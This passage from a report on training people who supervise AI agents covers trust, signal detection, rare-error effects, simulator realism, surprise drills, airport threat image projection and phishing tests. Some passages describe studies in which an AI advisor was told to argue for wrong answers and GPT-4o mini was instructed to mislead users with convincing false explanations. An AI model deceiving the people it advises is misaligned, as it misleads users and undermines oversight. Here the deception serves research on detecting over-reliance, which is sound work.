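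Seeing the model's results also reduced people's confidence in it more than seeing their own results reduced their confidence in themselves. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own results lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance.

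These participants had to choose between the model and a person for a whole round before seeing the predictions, whereas an operator can accept one output and reject the next. The experiments therefore measure willingness to use a tool, not d′. They are still a reason for trainers to worry about courses that show only failures.

Later research, reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) concludes from the literature that people sometimes prefer algorithms and sometimes avoid them, depending on the context. It also cites findings that people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms and quickly lose trust after even a minor error. The two attitudes are compatible if people start with high trust in a machine and lose it quickly.

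Nobody appears to have repeated the 2015 experiments with a current language model. The closest test is the last experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which people discussed science and logic questions with an advisor, either GPT-5 or another participant. They learned the right answer after each of the first four questions. On the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's own answer and was right about half the time. The table shows how often participants then adopted the advisor's answer.

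| Advisor | After four correct answers | After two correct and two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another person | 51% | 45% |

A mixed record made GPT-5 35 percentage points less persuasive, and human advisors only six points less, a drop that could be due to chance. Errors therefore reduced the machine's influence more, as in 2015. But GPT-5 with a mixed record was still about as persuasive as a person with a perfect one, so people did not abandon it for a worse human advisor. The human advisors also had less trust to lose, because they had persuaded only half of the people who disagreed with them on the first question, compared with 83% for GPT-5.

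People in the same experiment were poor at telling GPT-5's right answers from its wrong ones. They adopted its final answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. They therefore rejected 37% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.44.

Another experiment found no loss of trust, though it used a much simpler aid. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 people judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, with recommendations from an automated assistant. Over 300 images, the assistant's reliability fell in steps from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other. Participants learned the right answer after each image, yet their trust stayed about the same in both groups. Their accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, so they evidently kept relying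 on it. One likely reason is that the colours were split 51 to 49, so participants could hardly see the difference and had little besides the assistant to guide them.

Whether people lose trust in a machine seems to depend partly on whether they have an alternative they believe in. Dietvorst's participants had their own predictions to fall back on, and most operators have their own professional judgement, so trainers should take the risk seriously. The loss of trust need not be permanent, since the Berlin students regained theirs after about 20 correct diagnoses.

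### Trust that a simulator may create

Practice can also leave people trusting a system too much. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, the group that began with a perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, even after it was no better than a coin toss. A simulator session that starts with a long run of correct outputs could have the same effect.

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2026) warn in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that simulator training can foster "implicit trust" in automation among people who will supervise autonomous ships from the shore. They base this on a study by Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and colleagues (2024), *Future of maritime autonomy*, in which many cadets and experienced navigators kept trusting systems that the researchers had compromised. According to the review, this was partly because instructors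 had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned the set-up.

A 2022 conference paper with the same title, by Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam, describes the exercise. Sixty navigation students at a British university worked in groups on a simulated ship's bridge off Land's End. The researchers shifted the ship's GPS position by 300 metres every two minutes, as an attacker might. The students took eight minutes on average to notice, by which time the position was 1.2 kilometres out. They could have seen the error earlier, because the radar picture no longer matched the coastline on the electronic chart. Several groups did not think to use the radar or gyrocompass to check the position.

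The exercise shows that the students trusted their instruments too much, but it doesn't show that the simulator caused this. The conference paper reports no measure of trust before and after practice, and more than 60% of the students had trained at sea, so they may already have had the habit. Some may also have needed eight minutes because they lacked experience in checking a position.

The explanation about instructors is still plausible, and it applies to other simulators. A buyer in a purchasing exercise might accept the price list because the trainer provided it, then carry the habit back to work. To prevent this, a trainer could start some sessions by asking trainees to check the set-up, and occasionally plant an error in it. Zhang and colleagues recommend critical-thinking training and frequent emergency tests, but cite no evidence that either corrects the problem.

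Trainees' stated trust is a poor guide to their behavior. In a questionnaire before the exercise, 82.5% of the students said they trusted their navigation systems only slightly.

### Keeping suspicion in proportion

The simplest remedy is to include cases that the AI handles well, especially ones that look wrong. In the purchasing exercise, one order might be for 400 boxes of filters because the company is fitting out a large hospital. Buyers will approve it if they have learned to check pack sizes, but not if they have only learned to fear large numbers. Without such cases, the trainer cannot calculate a false-alarm rate.

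Some evidence suggests that a mixed record also makes people think harder. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the AI advisor got all four early questions wrong for some participants and two of them wrong for others. On the last question, the second group was better at telling good advice from bad, as measured by how far their confidence moved towards the AI's answer. However, the researchers urge caution because participants overall were no more likely to accept true claims than false ones.

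The best evidence that training can improve discernment comes from a related skill, spotting AI-generated images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute session with an expert, and then judged 40 more. The expert used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones to explain typical flaws, such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows, and warned against relying on any single clue.

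Accuracy rose from 72% by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain was on real images, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points (0.7 to 27.7). The analysts therefore raised fewer false alarms without missing more fakes, the opposite of what happened to the operator in the invented case. Earlier courses had often made people more suspicious. In one that Kamali and colleagues cite, people's accuracy rose by almost 20 points on AI-generated faces but fell by 5 points on real ones.

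It is unclear why this course did better. Only seven of the 57 images were real, so the warning about single clues may have mattered more. All the analysts took the course, so practice from judging the first 40 images may also have helped.

Explaining the cause of each failure should help because trainees then know what to be suspicious of. A buyer who knows that the 400 boxes came from a wrong unit in the price list can check units and pack sizes instead of doubting every order. People are unlikely to work out the cause alone. When researchers told an AI advisor to argue for the wrong answer every time, participants could tell that it was often wrong, but they rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations.

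The evidence that explaining errors helps operators is mostly indirect, because no experiment described here has given two groups the same planted errors and explained the causes to only one. The analysts' course explained each type of flaw with examples, and Kamali and colleagues cite another study in which a written checklist without examples or feedback made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude from research on ships that explaining a system's decisions improves operators' understanding more consistently than their trust.

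A trainer can also compare trainees' confidence with their accuracy. Suppose a buyer says they are 90% sure of each of 20 decisions but gets only 14 right, or 70%. The trainer should then look at the six mistakes. If most were rejections of correct orders, the buyer is too sure of their suspicions. If most were approvals of wrong orders, the buyer is too sure of the agent.

Feedback on one decision at a time may not be enough to correct overconfidence. Holland and Neyedli's participants were told after each of 300 decisions whether they were right, and their confidence in their own ability hardly changed. Trainees may therefore need the trainer to add up their results and show them the total, as Raka and colleagues propose for medical students, but none of the studies described here tested whether this makes trainees better judges.

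### How little a short test proves

Suppose a trainee catches eight of ten planted errors. By the Wilson method, a standard calculation for small samples, the 95% confidence interval for the trainee's true hit rate is about 49% to 94%. The trainee may be excellent or may miss about half of all errors. The interval narrows slowly as the test gets longer.

| Errors caught | 95% interval for the true hit rate |
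|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

If the pass mark is eight out of ten, a trainee who catches only 60% of errors on average will pass about one time in six. A perfect score on a very short test is not much better evidence. Peh and colleagues screen each of their test questions by having an AI attempt it alone five times, and they calculate that five failures show only that the AI's true success rate is below 45%. By the same calculation, a buyer who catches five out of five planted errors might still miss up to 45% of such errors.

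Improvement is even harder to demonstrate. A trainee might catch five of ten errors before a course and eight of ten afterwards, but a gain at least that large would occur about 17% of the time even if the course had no effect (one-sided Fisher's exact test).

Estimates of d′ are also imprecise because they combine the uncertainty in both rates. If the test also contains 30 correct outputs and the trainee rejects three of them, d′ is 2.12, with an approximate 95% interval from 1.0 to 3.2. That interval includes 1.39, the untrained operator's d′ in the invented case. Perfect scores need a correction because z(100%) is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend adding a half to the number caught and one to the number planted, so that ten out of ten counts as 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

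All these intervals assume that the errors are independent samples of what the operator will face. Ten orders that confuse boxes with single items are almost the same test repeated, and a trainee who knows to look for that mistake will catch them all. Peh and colleagues point out that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, so a trainer who wants to know how well someone checks in general needs many errors of different kinds.

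A single session can show the trainer what to discuss in the debriefing, but it is too short to certify anyone. Trainers can judge a course sooner than they can judge an individual trainee, because they can pool the trainees' results. If twenty trainees each face ten planted errors, there are 200 chances to catch an error, although the trainer has to account for how answers from the same person tend to be alike.

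## How closely should training match real work?

A test in which ten of 40 outputs are wrong shows how an operator copes with a 25% failure rate, but the rate in the actual job might be 1%. Failure rate is only one part of fidelity, the trainers' term for how closely an exercise reproduces the real task.

A training exercise for a buyer who supervises an AI purchasing agent can resemble real work in four ways. It can look the same, with the company's own ordering screen and usual suppliers. It can have a realistic workload, with a ringing phone and 60 orders to clear by lunch. It can keep the buyer from knowing when an error will come or what kind it will be. The share of wrong orders can also match the agent's real error rate. A trainer can provide any of these without the others. For example, an exercise with a perfect copy of the ordering screen is realistic only in appearance if every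 third order is wrong and the buyer has nothing else to do.

### Why training exaggerates the failure rate

Suppose the agent gets 1% of its orders wrong and the buyer spends a minute checking each order. The buyer would have to check about 1,000 orders to see ten errors, which would take almost 17 hours. If 20% of the orders are wrong, 50 orders and 50 minutes are enough. With an agent that errs once in 1,000 orders, practice at the real rate would take about a month of full-time work.

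Exaggerating the error rate in training can teach operators to judge outputs in a way that doesn't suit real work, because the best way to judge an output depends on how many outputs are wrong. Signal detection theory quantifies this dependence, using d′ for an operator's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and c for how much evidence of error they require before calling an output wrong.

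If accepting an error and rejecting a correct output are equally costly, the operator should reject an output whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. At a base rate of 1%, the odds before looking are 99 to 1 that the output is right. The evidence must therefore be at least 99 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. For a base rate p, this ratio is

β = (1 − p) / p

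If the theory's two bell curves are equally wide, an impression x standard deviations above the midpoint between them is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a wrong output. Setting that equal to β gives the best criterion:

c = ln β / d′

The table shows this for an operator with a d′ of 2, first with the criterion suited to training and then with the one suited to the job.

| | Best for 20% errors | Best for 1% errors |
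|---|---|---|
| β | 4 | 99 |
| Criterion c | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 62% | 10% |
| Right outputs rejected | 4.5% | 0.05% |
| Errors caught in 1,000 real outputs, ten of them wrong | about 6 | about 1 |
| Needless rejections in the same 1,000 | about 45 | fewer than 1 |

The operator is equally good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones in both columns, but catches six times as many errors with the training criterion. A trainer who expects the operator to keep catching 62% of errors at work could be far too optimistic. At the real error rate, the fully adapted operator makes about 9.5 mistakes per 1,000 outputs, hardly fewer than the ten made by someone who approves everything without looking.

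The training criterion leads to about 49 mistakes per 1,000, mostly needless rejections, so it makes sense only if accepted errors are much more harmful. To allow for unequal harm, β is multiplied by the harm of a needless rejection and divided by the harm of an accepted error. At a base rate of 1%, β is 4 only if an accepted error does 99/4, or about 25, times as much harm as a needless rejection.

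At lower ratios, a criterion between the two would be best. But if the choice is only between these two, the training criterion does less harm once an accepted error is about 8.5 times as harmful as an extra rejection, because it prevents about five accepted errors while adding 44 rejections.

Rarity lowers the hit rate less when the operator's d′ is higher. With a d′ of 3, the two hit rates would be 85% and 49%. Teaching buyers to open the supplier's catalogue, where they can verify the pack size, should therefore protect them better than teaching them to be wary.

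### Do people really adapt to rare errors?

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in a scan. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

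The formula predicts an even larger change. Someone who misses 7% of targets when half the items are targets, and who has no bias toward either answer, has a d′ of about 2.95 and should miss 53% when only 1% of items are targets. People seem to shift in the predicted direction but by less than predicted, perhaps because missing a target feels worse to them than a false alarm. The 10% hit rate in the table is therefore probably too low.

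*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where about half the images had a target with searches where at most 30% did. When targets were rarer, people's criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while d′ did not change reliably. The shift was larger when the gap between the two rates was wider. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

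The stable d′ is encouraging for training that exaggerates how often errors occur. If rarity affects only the criterion, what buyers learn about recognising a wrong order should carry over to work. However, these experiments tested people at two rates without training them at one and then testing them at another.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments where people were told after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An exercise with a realistic error rate and feedback on every order could therefore teach buyers to approve orders, the opposite of what the trainer wants. Feedback after a block of images had no reliable effect on the shift, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

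A field experiment shows how strongly the rate of positive cases in feedback can influence people. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied 290 people looking for cancerous white blood cells on an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Two-thirds of the images came without feedback, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. For the other third, users saw the correct answer after labelling each image, and the researchers set the share showing cancerous cells at either 20% or 50%.

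When 20% of the images with feedback showed cancerous cells, users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. The overall share of cancerous cells rose only from 20% to 30%, so users probably based their expectations largely on the images with feedback. But prizes depended only on those images, which gave users a reason to use whatever criterion worked best on them. A trainer who scores buyers on an exercise with many errors gives them the same incentive.

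A second opinion is a weaker safeguard when everyone has adapted to the same low rate. In another experiment that Epping and colleagues analysed, students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. The majority view of seven students missed even more, because each student was more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell.

People in these experiments searched for targets rather than for an AI's mistakes. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested rare AI errors directly. Online participants looked for a perfect letter T among letters with off-centre crossbars, while a simulated AI drew a box around the letter it identified as the T. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy from 50% to 95%. Participants received no feedback, and they were less likely to notice the AI's errors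 when it was very accurate. They also did much worse when it missed a T than when it boxed the wrong letter.

This fits the prediction, though people may also have searched less carefully once they trusted the boxes. Foroughi and colleagues had earlier found that people detected failures about equally well on displays with different reliability. That result does not necessarily conflict with the prediction, because their participants watched three displays at once and may have applied one criterion to all of them.

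### Preventing the return to old habits

If operators readapt to rare errors, a trainer can try to periodically restore the criterion they used in training. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as expected from a change in criterion.

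These bursts resemble short refresher sessions. Their effect carried over into the stretches that followed, but an experimental session is much shorter than the months between most training courses. In the process-control experiment, people who trained on an unreliable system became complacent when they then used a reliable one, so the effect may not last even a few hours.

Telling buyers the real error rate may not have the same effect as letting them experience it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites research in which expectations affected searches differently depending on whether they came from experience or instructions. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers told people they had missed targets when there were none, which made them more willing to report a target. In operator training, such false feedback would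 defeat the purpose of keeping an accurate record of planted errors, and buyers who discovered the deception might stop believing the debriefings.

A company could also ask the buyer only to estimate how likely each order is to be wrong, and the company would then reject every order whose estimate is above a fixed cut-off. If an accepted error costs 25 times as much as a needless rejection, the cut-off should be about 4%, because at that point the expected costs of the two mistakes are equal.

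Epping and colleagues' results give this idea some support, but the benefit depended on how people's answers were combined and corrected. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, averaging nine people's estimates and correcting them against the images with known answers reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Averaging yes-or-no answers from nine people left misses at 28%, and correcting each person's estimates separately raised that person's misses to almost 60%. The researchers still counted a cell as cancerous only when the estimate was above 50%, a cut-off that suits cases where misses and false alarms are equally serious. Better estimates will not prevent serious misses unless the company also lowers the cut-off.

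### Practising for surprise

Even a planted error that is realistic in every detail can be easy to catch if the trainee knows it is coming. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, a 2015 article from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports this effect in 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, whom the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested in a lifelike simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies followed the familiar training drills, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms.

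The pilots knew the right responses but had not practised recognising when to use them. Geven says in the article that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms. Casner's advice is to "change it up and sometimes take them by surprise". Similarly, a buyer who has spent an hour practising spotting wrong pack sizes might catch every one in the exercise, then miss one at work in an order that arrives between two phone calls.

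Landman and colleagues found that pilots followed the stall recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them (reported in PsyPost, 2018). One pilot said he had been expecting a different task and had to change his frame of mind quickly. Landman said at the time that the finding showed the danger of ignoring surprise, but not how to train for it.

The team then compared two ways of training. Twenty airline pilots practised for about half an hour in a simulated light aircraft unfamiliar to most of them, each flying 14 short runs with engine or rudder failures. Ten pilots learned in advance what would fail, and repeated each kind of failure before going on to the next. The other ten had mixed failures, with changes in the wind, the timing and the side affected. Before each pair of runs, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong. After the first run, the instructor told them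 what had gone wrong and how to respond.

In the main test, one engine gradually lost power and the rudder then became much less effective. To land, the pilots had to work out something they had not explicitly practised. Nine of the ten pilots who had trained with variety landed on the runway. Of the other ten, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in landings less than 1% of the time.

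The varied practice seemed less successful at the time because those pilots took longer to identify the failures. A trainer who judged the two methods by performance during practice might have chosen the wrong one.

The varied practice did not make pilots better at handling surprises in general. Before the main test, both groups faced a faulty airspeed reading, a problem unrelated to engines or rudders, and did not differ significantly in identifying it. This agrees with the Berlin results, in which practice on one kind of failure did little for another. The experiment changed predictability and variety together, so it does not show which mattered more. The test also followed soon after the practice, so it does not show how long any benefit lasts.

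For the purchasing agent, the trainer could mix wrong pack sizes with old prices and closed suppliers, change where each error appears, and leave some sessions without errors. The buyer would try to find the problem before hearing the explanation. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* distinguishes surprising events, which are rare, unfamiliar or hard to explain, from startling ones, which are sudden, loud or threatening. A wrong purchase order can be surprising but is seldom startling, so the training would not need sirens or flashing screens.

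Even a well-designed exercise may make operators look faster than they are. In Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, David Woods of Ohio State University says that pilots tend to react more quickly to problems in a simulator, and that a response that takes five to ten seconds there might take twice as long in flight. If an operator has 15 seconds to stop an AI agent, a ten-second response in training may still be too slow in real work.

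### The first failure after a reliable run

The first failure an operator sees is a particular kind of surprise. In a 2015 experiment, Wickens and colleagues had people diagnose faults in a simulated process-control plant. A decision aid gave perfect advice on several faults, then without warning stopped advising one group and gave another group wrong advice. A control group never had the aid.

While the aid worked, it made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. When it failed, all three got worse. Wrong advice harmed accuracy much more than missing advice, which mainly slowed people down. Operators who get no recommendation know they have to find the answer themselves, but a wrong recommendation gives them no such signal. Switching the AI off in an exercise is useful practice for working without it, but a poor substitute for practice with an AI that gives wrong advice.

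In his talk slides, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens considers systems that fail so rarely that a typical user never sees a failure. He recommends exposing people to a failure in training, so that their first one doesn't happen at work. He calls this "inoculation" and cites the Berlin experiments, which support it only when the failure at work is the same kind as the one in training.

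Training for a first failure also requires a different exercise from practice at a 20% error rate. The trainer needs a run of correct outputs long enough for the buyer to settle into a routine, followed by a single wrong one. The run may not need to be long, since students in the Berlin simulation accepted a false diagnosis after only five correct ones. The timing of the error can also matter. In an older flight-simulation experiment, more people noticed a single automation failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. A trainer who always puts the error near the start may therefore overestimate how well buyers notice errors.

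### Appearance and workload

A realistic simulator does not guarantee realistic practice. The 747 pilots performed perfectly and then badly in the same expensive simulator, depending on how the emergencies arose. In the comparison of predictable and varied training, the pilots with varied practice learned how the simulated aircraft behaved, even though it was a small propeller plane and the cockpit resembled a jet's. AutoCAMS displays graphs and menus and looks nothing like the inside of a spacecraft, yet it reproduced both careless checking and the failure to take in information while looking at it.

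These experiments show that people can learn useful skills, and make revealing mistakes, in a simulator that doesn't look realistic. None of the experiments compared a simple simulator with a lifelike one, so they cannot show how much a realistic appearance adds.

Some physical details matter because the trainee's decision depends on them. The Flight Safety Foundation describes American requirements for simulators used to teach recovery from a full stall. These simulators must model how the aircraft behaves when its nose is too high for the airflow, and test pilots who have experienced real stalls must evaluate them. Simulators that don't meet these requirements may be used only to teach the approach to a stall, because pilots might otherwise learn to respond to behavior that the real aircraft doesn't show. A lack of data from manufacturers can make accurate modeling difficult, and trainers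 may similarly lack good records of an AI system's real errors.

Copying a sensation badly can also be worse than leaving it out. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, one pilot estimated that training convincingly recreated the bodily illusions of flight only 10–15% of the time. Another found training unhelpful when what he saw conflicted with what he felt, but useful when the two matched, even if the scene was unrealistic. These are two pilots' opinions, but they suggest that consistency between sight and sensation can matter more than realism.

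Most people who supervise AI do so at a screen, so a trainer can easily make an exercise look real by using a copy of the actual ordering software. The important details are those that affect the buyer's judgement, such as whether the catalogue is already open beside the order or one click away, as it is at work. If it is already open, the buyer practises reading the pack size but not deciding to look it up.

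Workload takes more effort to reproduce but is probably more useful to include, because competing tasks encourage complacency. In the flight-simulation experiment, people doing three tasks at once were worse at noticing automation failures than at noticing engine faults when flying manually. A buyer who can find errors in a quiet room may still miss them on a busy morning. A trainer could add emails, phone calls and a deadline, then see which checks the buyer skips.

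### Starting easy or starting realistic

A course can begin with obvious errors, one type at a time, and gradually make them subtler and rarer, as Raka and colleagues propose for medical students who correct AI-written notes. Beginners need to know what an error looks like before they can search for one. If they start with subtle errors at a rate of 1%, they may notice none during a session and believe until the debriefing that the system was always right. A long run of correct outputs at the start can also build trust that later errors do not remove, as it did among Holland and Neyedli's participants.

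But easy practice can mislead trainees about the job. Someone who has seen only orders ten times too large may expect errors to be obvious, and want stronger evidence before rejecting an order that is only slightly wrong. Trainees who practise one type of error at a time, as the less successful group of pilots did, also know in advance what to look for. Those pilots were experienced, however, and only the aircraft was new to them. A newly hired buyer who doesn't yet know how suppliers describe pack sizes may need more guidance at first.

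A reasonable compromise is to start with a short stage of easy errors and introduce variety long before the error rate becomes realistic. If each order takes one minute, a course for buyers might look like this.

| Stage | Orders | Planted errors | What buyers know beforehand | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising errors | 20 | 8 obvious ones | Which types will appear | After each order |
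| Mixed practice | 50 | 10 of varying difficulty | That some orders are wrong | After each order |
| Near-normal work, with interruptions | 150 | 2 subtle ones, both late | That there may or may not be errors | In the debriefing |

The whole course would take less than four hours, plus debriefings. In the last stage, buyers get feedback only at the end, so that they don't learn from a long series of "correct" messages to approve everything. This stage's error rate of 1.3% is close to the real one in the example, but it contains only two errors, far too few to measure anyone's hit rate. The trainer would use the middle stage to estimate d′ and the last to see whether a buyer still checks after two hours without an error.

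The numbers are illustrative, and none of the experiments described here compared this sequence with a course realistic from the start. A fair comparison would give two groups of buyers the same errors and the same total practice time, then test both at the real error rate some weeks later.

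## Can errors be planted in real work?

Buyers on a training course know they are in training, however realistic the course is. A company could get around this by planting an occasional wrong order among the real ones that a buyer approves every day. The workload, the interruptions and the low error rate would be real, and nothing would prompt the buyer to take special care. But the company would lose most of its containment, because a buyer who missed the error could spend €12,000 with a real supplier in one click. AESIA and AVSC both keep planted failures out of live operation.

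### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, argue that organisations should sometimes plant errors in real work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse and observes whether people follow it. Anyone who rejects the mistake passes. The drill is meant to detect over-reliance, which they define as trying to follow AI advice "for a problem that they would solve more effectively on their own".

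A drill can't fully test for this, because it shows what people accepted but not what they would have done without the AI. A doctor who approves a wrong drug dose may not have known the right one. Hunter and colleagues assume that doctors working alone give reliable medical information. A hospital could check this assumption by giving the same cases to similar doctors without the AI, as the Berlin researchers did with the 14 students who worked without AFIRA.

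Their main example is an AI that drafts replies to patients' emails, which doctors can edit or send unchanged. The proposal has five steps.

1. **Choose the mistake.** It should be serious enough to matter but not obvious. About one email in a thousand would contain a small, medically important error. Where nobody can say how bad an answer must be before a person would do better alone, investigators can plant mistakes of varying severity and see which ones people miss.
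2. **Assess the risk.** Investigators ask how sure they are that they can stop the drill before it does harm. They should be less sure when time is short or decisions are irreversible. In the example, the system blocks all outgoing emails during a drill, and a doctor with an urgent reply can suspend it.
3. **Run the drill.** The system flags a doctor who tries to send the faulty email.
4. **Look for harm.** Investigators correct any consequences, watch for anxiety and low morale, and debrief staff so that they don't become too sceptical of the AI.
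5. **Correct over-reliance.** The doctor first gets a simple warning. Repeated failures could lead to a course, and widespread ones to a change in procedures or even the removal of the AI.

Hunter and colleagues rule out live drills for nuclear command and control, where an AI must never mislead its user. For military operators who assess threats, they would allow drills only in a dedicated training environment.

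A language model can write the errors to be planted. When Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user, it gave a convincing but wrong explanation of a heart sound that it usually identified correctly. In live work, though, an error that a clinician has written and reviewed would be safer.

No organisation appears to have published a record of a reliance drill. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions for an hour, some without AI, some with AI, and some with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback. They report no results, and a one-hour test would reveal little about daily work. The closest official suggestion is in *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. It lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check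 that human review of AI decisions is meaningful, but gives no example.

### Planted weapons at airports

Airports have planted false threats in live work for at least 20 years, using a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, a message shows whether the item is artificial. If it is, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about mixing artificial signals with real ones for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

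In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Software planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. The share that screeners detected rose over time, perhaps because they became more skilled or because they recognised images the airport had used before. The study had no comparison group without planted images, so the rise does not show that planting images helps screeners find real weapons.

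The scores do reflect a real skill. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners, who found 79% of them. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. However, screeners detected a larger share of planted threats than of real ones, so a screener who scores 90% on planted images may catch fewer than 90% of real weapons.

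Experiments with comparison groups give mixed results. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had people look for artificial tumours in simulated scans, 4% of which contained one. In one condition, two people independently checked each scan. In the other, only one person did, and the time saved went into extra scans with planted tumours, raising the share with a tumour to 44%. Planting increased both hits and false alarms, without a convincing gain in d′. But Chen and Howe also describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets improved the d′ of professional baggage screeners and of cytologists looking for cervical cancer.

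In *CCTV*, 73 people watched a 90-minute video from an industrial plant. Two of the three groups saw a version with graphic objects inserted, but this made no statistically significant difference. Planted targets seem to make people more willing to raise an alarm, at least when there are many, but it is uncertain whether they improve people's judgment. The airport data can't show whether they do, because the system didn't separate false alarms from rejections for things like oversized bottles.

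Screeners may also learn to recognize planted images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from their airport. About one in six planted images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect on detection was small. Without the badly aligned images, screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. Still, a screener who looks for bad alignment could miss a real bomb.

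The analogy with AI supervision fails in at least two ways. The scanner in this system shows a bag without recommending a decision, so a planted knife tests how well the screener searches, not how readily they defer to a machine. Removing the knife also leaves the true image intact, but a doctor who has read false medical advice may remember it after the correction.

Airports can also run far more tests. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needs to see about 100 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. The average screener saw 345 in six months. At one planted error per thousand emails, a doctor who sends 30 emails a day would need about 15 years to reach 100. Drills at that rate could reveal a problem across a hospital, but almost nothing about an individual doctor.

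### Simulated phishing

Many employers send their staff fake scam emails and teach anyone who clicks the link how to spot the next one. Hunter and colleagues regard this as a model for reliance drills. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial of the method with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre.

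The organisation randomly divided employees into five groups. Each employee received one fake email a month, from a set of ten. In four groups, a click led to a page that revealed the test and gave advice. The advice was either general or about that particular email, and either static or interactive. In the control group, a click led to an ordinary error page.

The groups with lessons had a click rate 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The choice of email mattered much more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about vacation policy. An organisation could therefore appear to improve by sending easier emails, and so could a company that planted easier AI errors.

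The effect was probably small partly because the lessons reached few people. In a typical month only about 10% of employees clicked, and the rest got no lesson. Many of the rest were still vulnerable to phishing, since 56% of all employees clicked at least once during the trial. Those who did get a lesson mostly ignored it. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24%. Completion was no lower among people who had already seen a lesson, so fatigue was probably not the cause.

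Among employees who received an interactive lesson, those who completed it had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who didn't. They may have been more careful to begin with. But completing a static lesson brought no such benefit, which is some evidence that the interactive exercise itself helped.

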